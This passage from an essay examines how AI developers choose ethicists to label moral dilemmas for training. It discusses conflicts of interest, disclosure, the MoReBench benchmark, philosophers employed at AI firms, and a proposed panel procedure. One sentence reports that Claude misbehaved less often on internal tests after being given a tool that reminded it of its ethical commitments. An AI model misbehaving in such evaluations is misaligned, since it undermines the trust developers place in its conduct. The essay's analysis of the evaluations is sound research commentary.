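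The objection is much weaker in clearer cases. Suppose the ethics consultant assesses a sensor that lets care homes monitor residents with dementia in their bedrooms. The manufacturer pays her £30,000 a year and will probably stop if she objects to its product. She concludes that the monitoring is permissible. The developer's staff can see the problem without knowing whether she is right. They only have to realize that her fee doesn't make the monitoring permissible. The manufacturer would agree, since it would never offer the fee as an argument for the sensor.

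Outsiders can also check that the consultant gains by giving a particular answer, whereas Douglass would have gained from the end of slavery even if nobody had asked his opinion. A selector can use this difference to identify people whose income depends on their verdicts. But it doesn't distinguish Douglass from the slave owners, who would have kept their profits whatever opinion they gave. Hoffmann's objection still applies to people who, like them, have a stake in what happens.

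Even the consultant's verdicts on the manufacturer's products provide some evidence. Suppose that without the fee she would approve 80% of acceptable products and 20% of unacceptable ones, and that the fee raises these figures to 90% and 60%. If half of all products are acceptable, one that she approves has an 80% chance of being acceptable without the fee but only a 60% chance with it. But when she objects to a product, she has an 80% chance of being right with or without the fee. The staff should therefore discount her approvals but take her objections as seriously as before. They also have no reason to ignore her opinion about the man who refused antibiotics, because the manufacturer has no interest in that case.

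### Disclosing one's own biases

The staff can adjust for the fee only if they know about it. Gauckler (2022), in *Expert identification for ethics expertise informed by feminist epistemology*, proposes that ethics experts should disclose not only their finances but also their implicit biases and their "situated ignorance" (roughly, what their place in society keeps them from knowing). Gauckler thinks the best choice for a layperson is an expert who does this and also has training in moral philosophy and experience with the topic. The expert helps the layperson consider everything relevant, but the layperson's reasons for her conclusion should be largely her own.

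Disclosure suits this purpose well because the staff can use it even if they can't judge the economist's verdict. If he says he has never cared for a sick relative, they know to ask the nurse what he may have missed.

An ethicist's disclosure of his biases is much weaker evidence that he judges well. People can disclose only the biases they know about, and Ellis and Schwitzgebel think that rationalization is largely unconscious. A thoughtful applicant might list six biases while a far more biased one sincerely listed none. The debating coach could also recite a modest list because he knows that audiences trust people who admit their faults. Gauckler concedes that deliberate manipulation can't really be avoided.

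Disclosing an interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers suggested higher values when the estimators knew about this incentive, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. An ethicist who has disclosed her fee might similarly feel free to favour her client.

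The developer should therefore check disclosures where it can. Payments leave records, so it can ask each applicant for a list of clients and reject anyone who deliberately leaves one out. Biases are harder to check, but an applicant's labels provide some evidence. If the economist says he tends to undervalue family ties, the staff can check whether he disagrees with the other applicants mainly about cases involving families. If he does, he has probably noticed a real difference from them, but he might be wrong to call it a bias, because the others may overvalue family ties.

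## How do AI developers choose ethicists, and how could they choose better?

Some researchers have already hired people for work much like the developer's. In October 2025, researchers from several universities, the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for testing how AI models reason about ethics. They wanted people with a PhD related to moral philosophy or equivalent experience, and they recruited 53, according to *MoReBench* (2025). Thirty-four had doctorates (counting law degrees), and the other 19 had a bachelor's or master's degree and professional experience related to moral philosophy. The researchers don't mention testing anyone's moral judgment when they describe how they recruited.

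### What the MoReBench experts did

For each dilemma, one of the experts wrote marking criteria rather than a verdict, listing at least 20 things that a good answer should or shouldn't do and giving each a weight from −3 to +3. In one dilemma, a climbing team in the Himalayas can collect valuable medical data by pushing on to a summit, but its most reliable climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Stating a clear conclusion has a weight of +3, and recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague has a weight of −3. An answer can get full marks whether it recommends pushing on or turning back.

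A second expert reviewed each list, with instructions to remove any criterion that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject. This rule keeps out one person's eccentric opinions, but in 1800 it would also have kept out Bentham's view that animal suffering matters morally.

To test the criteria, the researchers then had two experts independently judge whether models' answers to 100 dilemmas met each criterion. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 means they agreed only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agreed. That is high, but two people can agree that an answer mentions Alex's safety and still disagree about whether the team should turn back.

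Six experts also answered 30 of the dilemmas at three levels, imitating an average middle schooler, a college student and a trained philosopher. Scores differed significantly between the three levels, so the criteria pick out what philosophers regard as good reasoning. Treating this as evidence that philosophers reason well would be circular, since the same kind of expert wrote both the criteria and the answers.

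Five other experts then wrote philosopher-level answers defending the opposite conclusions, and these scored about the same as the first set (0.55 against 0.53). The researchers wanted this result because they think the dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. But a developer that needs labels can't use this marking scheme to tell whose are right, because it scores opposite conclusions about equally.

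For 150 examples, the researchers asked for criteria based on one of five moral theories, such as Kant's. A philosophy degree is a much better proxy for expertise in this task, because someone who has studied Kant should know what his theory implies, whether or not it is correct.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, question how well the experts followed the instruction that a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to check 11,450 of the criteria, and it flagged 44% as breaking this rule. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those criteria and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Making criteria easier to meet always raises scores, so the increase doesn't prove that the originals were faulty. But if even half of the flagged criteria did break the rule, then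 more than a fifth of those checked were faulty even though one qualified expert wrote them and another reviewed them.

### Other tests of moral competence

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticize earlier tests for concentrating on verdicts. They grade five abilities:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case;
- judging how important each feature is;
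- giving moral reasons that connect the features to the case;
- reaching a coherent overall judgment;
- recognizing when more information is needed.

According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Kilov and colleagues score models against a baseline that ethicists set. A model that weighed the features better than the ethicists did could therefore lose marks for doing so.

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating moral competence in language models. It distinguishes giving acceptable answers from being able to give them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* explains the roadmap's warning about a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another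 difficulty that Haas and colleagues raise, which is that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. One acceptable verdict therefore reveals little about which considerations produced it.

People can produce facsimiles too. The debating coach could write a page about the man with dementia that reads exactly like the work of someone who cares about him. The developer could apply the roadmap's distinction to its applicants by changing one consideration at a time and checking whether their labels change when they should. As with the consistency tests, deciding when the labels should change can take moral judgment.

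*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to avoid a human baseline by testing for structural conditions before anyone decides which values a model should have. The developer would then not have to choose experts at that stage. But the test would also pass some terrible judges, since Hare's fanatic would probably meet any condition that concerns only how his judgments fit together.

### The ethicists whom companies employ and consult

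AI companies also hire philosophers directly. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) names five at Google DeepMind and four at Anthropic, and says that a fifth, Harvey Lederman, was joining Anthropic in July to work on "alignment and character". Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI może mieć moralność?* ("Can AI have morality?"), which summarizes *New York Times* reporting, says that each company employs at least six.

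Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) gives the backgrounds of several philosophers at AI companies. Amanda Askell studied at New York University and Oxford, and worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic after seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Iason Gabriel, who has a background in political philosophy, taught at Oxford before joining DeepMind, and Henry Shevlin came to DeepMind from Cambridge to work on subjects that include machine consciousness. These biographies list degrees, university posts and former employers, but they don't show how often anyone's moral judgments have been right. The companies may have learned much more from interviews. For some of the jobs this hardly matters, because Shevlin can study machine consciousness without being unusually good at judging ethical dilemmas in hospitals.

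Choosing well matters more when the people chosen decide what values a model should have. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has two philosophers as its lead authors, and its title page thanks external reviewers without naming them. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts came from fields including law, psychology and philosophy. Askell wrote most of the text, and Askell and colleagues also credit Holden Karnofsky with significant contributions. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith used to work. This connection makes their agreement weaker evidence, though it doesn't make either of them a worse judge.

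Anthropic has since consulted more widely. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes its meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic doesn't name the participants, say how it chose them or report how much they agreed. It did test one idea from the meetings. Some scholars of character had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude then misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the reminder itself helped or just the pause to use the tool. Testing the idea is better than judging it by who suggested it, but Anthropic decided what counted as misbehaviour, so the test can't show whether the scholars are right where they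 disagree with Anthropic.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that the company had "consulted like hundreds of moral philosophers" and in the end had to "make some decisions", as quoted in theaiphilosopher's *The Disturbing Sam Altman Interview That Should Alarm Us All*. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* makes the much stronger claim that OpenAI "employed" them. In the quoted remark, Altman doesn't name the philosophers, explain how they were chosen, or say what happened when they disagreed.

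OpenAI has published more about how its own staff make these decisions. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes. Dozens of people have written parts of the Spec, and a broad group from departments including research, engineering, product, safety, policy and legal approves the final text. OpenAI's list of departments doesn't mention ethicists, and working at OpenAI is the only qualification it gives. OpenAI says staff often reach consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely, but doesn't say how often.

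For *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), the company also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. A survey lets a company avoid deciding who the experts are. It can show that a rule is unpopular, which is a good reason to reconsider it. But it can't show that a popular rule is right, since the crowd at Smyth's public execution would have approved of the execution.

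Critics quoted by The Week suspect companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look responsible. Whatever the companies' motives, an employed ethicist has an interest in keeping her job. The staff should therefore discount her approvals but not her objections, as with the consultant whom the sensor manufacturer pays.

Companies also pay philosophers for smaller jobs. In a comment on the Daily Nous list, the philosopher Samuel Elgin describes giving a model a dilemma, asking it what we ought to do and why, challenging the weak points of its argument, and reporting on how well it reasoned. His training suits this work, but it would be a weaker qualification if the company used his reports to decide what the model should conclude.

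### Why three good signs can amount to one

A doctorate in moral philosophy, a university post and a job at a leading AI company look like three separate reasons to trust someone. Suppose that before the staff know anything about an applicant, they think there is a 50% chance that she is a reliable judge. If each sign is 1.5 times as common among reliable judges as among unreliable ones, and the signs are independent, the odds that she is reliable become

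1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375,

which is a probability of about 77%.

Now imagine 100 reliable candidates and 100 unreliable ones. Sixty of the reliable ones and 40 of the unreliable ones trained at a well-known philosophy department. Everyone who trained there has a doctorate, excellent references and a polished way of giving reasons, and nobody else has any of the three. Each sign is still 1.5 times as common among reliable candidates as among unreliable ones. But the same 100 people have all three, and 60 of them are reliable, so once you know a candidate has one sign, the other two add no information.

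| Signs in the applicant's favour | Chance of being reliable if the signs are independent | Chance if all the signs reflect the same training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% |

Most real applications fall somewhere between the last two columns. A selector can estimate where an application falls by asking how much more common each sign is among reliable judges than unreliable ones, counting only judges who already have the earlier signs. If the second sign is only 1.2 times as common among the reliable judges and the third 1.1 times, the odds rise to 1.98 and the probability to 66%.

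An applicant's chance of being reliable also depends on how many candidates are reliable to begin with. If only 20% are, three independent signs of reliability raise that chance to 46%, and three that all reflect the same training raise it to 27%. A selector could easily be impressed by the long list of qualifications of someone who is probably not a reliable judge.

A second sign of moral expertise is more useful when someone could easily have the first without it. A philosopher's publications add little to her doctorate, since the same skills earned her both. If she admits in a debate that she overlooked a patient's terror of needles, that adds more, because many people with doctorates would have found a way to deny it.

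### How a selector's views reach a model that judges experts

A developer that chooses ethicists badly may get worse at choosing them. Imagine that moral philosophers are evenly divided over whether doctors should follow documents like the one the man with dementia signed. The developer's staff think doctors should, and they are unintentionally twice as likely to hire a philosopher who agrees. If they hire 30 philosophers, about 20 will share their view.

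The developer then trains a model on the majority's label for each case, and the model learns that such documents should be followed. The profession was split 50–50 and the people the developer hired were split 67–33, but the model has learned only one of the two views. A year later, the developer uses the model to shortlist applicants for the next project, and it gives low marks to those who would override the document, as half of the profession would.

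The staff may never notice this, because the new recruits will agree with the old ones, with the model and with the staff. All of this agreement goes back to one opinion the staff held at the beginning. This is a runaway echo chamber of the kind Nguyen describes, but it can reach many more people than a personal one, because anyone who asks the finished model which ethicists are worth reading will get an answer influenced by the same opinion.

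Companies already have some parts of this loop. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among the contributors to a document that "directly shapes Claude's behavior". GPT-5.4 was checking the work of moral philosophers when it judged 44% of the MoReBench criteria too narrow. Its own answers were among those that Zhu and Lazar rescored, but there is little sign that it favoured itself, since its score rose by 19.6 points and the average rise was 18.4. It was also checking only how general the criteria were, but a developer could easily ask a model whether criteria are morally right and treat the answer as an outside opinion.

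MoReBench's comparison of opposite conclusions suggests a safeguard. Before a model grades any applicants, the developer can test it on pairs of essays that skilled writers have made equally good, one arguing that the doctors may treat the man and the other that they may not. If the model consistently prefers one side, it shouldn't grade essays on that subject. This test works only for questions with good arguments on both sides, because a preference for the case against torture isn't a bias that needs correcting. The developer should also have human graders who had no part in training the model review a random sample of the applicants it rejects.

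### A procedure for the ten applicants

The developer should write down its selection rules before it reads any applications. Otherwise its staff could relax a threshold for someone they like and believe they had always meant to.

The developer can begin by excluding people, because the available tests are much better at identifying people with poor moral judgment than at ranking those with good judgment. Suppose the novelist makes four mistakes on the 40 agreed cases and can't explain any of them. The economist deliberately leaves a client off his list of payments. The retired judge reverses his label on 22 of 50 pairs of equivalent cases. Allowing for chance, his long-run reversal rate is probably between 31% and 58%, which would put him below the developer's standard of being right about 85% of cases. The developer excludes all three, leaving seven candidates.

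The developer keeps the ethics consultant even though a manufacturer of care-home sensors pays her, but it doesn't ask her about that manufacturer's products. The developer also has to treat itself as a source of bias, because an applicant who hopes for another contract has a reason to give labels it will like. The developer should pay everyone a fixed fee, settle in advance how long the work will last, and give any cases about its own products to people who have agreed not to work for it again.

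Next, for each of 20 hard cases, the seven list what matters, what else they would want to know and what would change their mind, and they put their label on a separate page. Two graders from outside the company mark the lists without seeing the names or the labels. Hiding the names keeps the graders from counting a philosopher's doctorate a second time. Without the labels, it is also harder for them to reward people who agree with them, though some labels will be easy to guess from the lists.

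Kilov and colleagues' five abilities would make a good marking scheme, with one change. Graders should mark what an applicant says about the importance of each feature last, after handing in their other marks, because it usually reveals the label. The developer should also limit the length of the lists. *MoReBench* adjusts some of its scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

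The developer should use these marks to set a minimum standard, not to rank candidates. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria for 100 of the MoReBench dilemmas and compared them with the experts' criteria. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of what the experts had included. Llama 3.2 3B, a small and much less capable model from 2024, covered 81%. If a test of listing the right considerations separates these two models so poorly, it is unlikely to show whether the nurse or the philosopher is the better judge.

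Suppose all seven pass. The developer now needs three people who are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Their backgrounds are a better guide to this than their labels, because the developer can't tell shared mistakes from shared knowledge using labels alone. If both philosophers are right 75% of the time but make all the same mistakes, any panel that includes both will be right 75% of the time, since they will always outvote the third member. If the nurse and the rabbi are each right 70% of the time, and nobody's mistakes are related, the majority of a panel of one philosopher, the nurse and the rabbi will be right about 80% of the time.

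Variety helps only if everyone on the panel is reasonably good. If the rabbi were guessing, the majority would be right less than 73% of the time, and the developer would do better to hire one philosopher. The MoReBench recruits came from ten countries, but 83% were from the United States, Britain or Canada, and a shared culture can produce shared mistakes just as a shared education can.

Nothing so far has excluded the debating coach, who is careful, consistent and good at lists. The staff can reasonably pass him over because they have no reason to expect good moral judgment from him. The philosophers have spent years thinking about moral questions, the nurse and the aid worker have seen what happens to people, and the rabbi has advised families for decades. These are weak reasons to expect good judgment, but they are better than the coach's main qualification, which is that he wins arguments.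 If the staff can't choose between two people, such as the philosophers, they should draw lots, because otherwise they will probably choose the one whose opinions they like.

The three panel members should label each case separately before they discuss it, and the developer should keep all three labels. The next table shows what the developer would lose by keeping only the majority label, assuming that the philosopher is right 75% of the time, the nurse and the rabbi are each right 70% of the time, and the two possible labels are equally likely to be correct.

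| How the panel divides | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 94% |
| The philosopher and the nurse outvote the rabbi | 75% |
| The philosopher and the rabbi outvote the nurse | 75% |
| The nurse and the rabbi outvote the philosopher | 64% |

A model trained only on the majority's labels will learn to treat all four kinds of case as equally certain, while training it on the separate labels can teach it to be less confident about the last kind. Keeping the dissents also makes mistakes easier to repair. If the staff discover in two years that the philosopher has a blind spot about religious families, they can review every case where she outvoted the rabbi.

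This procedure takes more work and time than hiring the three applicants with the best degrees, because it needs two outside graders, several hundred extra labels and some weeks of waiting between repeated cases. It may still choose a worse panel than hiring by degree would, and the developer wouldn't find out. But it doesn't count the same sign of expertise several times, and it gives staff fewer chances to let their own moral opinions decide who gets the job.

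### Using ethicists for analysis

Martin Hoffmann proposes using ethicists' analysis without accepting their verdicts, which would avoid much of this work. The developer would hire the consultant and the philosophers to explain the 200 cases but wouldn't ask anyone for a verdict. The finished model would give the considerations on each side to the daughter of the man with dementia and leave the decision to her.

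This proposal has advantages. The developer can test for analytical skill. If the analysis leaves something out, the daughter may notice, because she knows her father. The proposal also fits much of what developers already pay for. The MoReBench experts wrote criteria meant to suit either conclusion, and Elgin assesses arguments.

Analysis is not fully neutral, because someone has to decide which considerations to include and which to put first. The *MoReBench* experts gave some criteria three times the weight of others, so a model that learns from those weights is partly learning their view of how much each consideration matters. Similarly, giving a daughter five paragraphs about respecting documents and one about her father's happiness is partly advising her to follow the documents.

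The proposal has a larger drawback when no person is there to decide. About 41% of the MoReBench dilemmas put an AI system in charge of a decision. In one, a system that coaches young chess players must choose whether to help them less because they are coming to depend on it. It can't only describe the considerations, since it will either go on helping as before or not. MoReBench's instructions therefore allow the criteria for such cases to require a definite answer.

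If the ethicists supply only analysis, the developer's staff will in practice have to reach the verdict. By Altman's account, OpenAI consulted philosophers and then made the decisions itself. The staff may well read the analysis carefully, but nobody chose them for their moral judgment, and the staff in this example don't trust their own opinions about the cases. The problem of whom to trust therefore remains when a developer refuses to rely on experts' verdicts, because the decision passes to people whose moral judgment nobody has tested.

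A company can reduce the number of moral verdicts it needs. OpenAI wants its models to follow the instructions of developers and users within fixed limits, partly because it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also tells models to prefer reversible actions. Both policies are sensible, but the fixed limits are themselves verdicts, and some decisions have no fully reversible option. In the dementia case, the man may die without antibiotics, and giving them overrides his refusal even if the doctors stop the next day.

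The developer can combine the two approaches. Suppose its model receives 1,000 difficult moral questions, and a person will make the decision in 900 of them. The model can offer analysis without a verdict for those. In the other 100, the model has to act. It will act wrongly in about 40 cases if it follows labels from staff who are right 60% of the time, and in about 20 if it follows labels from a panel that is right 80% of the time. The panel is worth its cost for those 100 cases if the developer has good enough reason to believe it is more accurate than the staff. The staff should make the same comparison before they overrule the panel.
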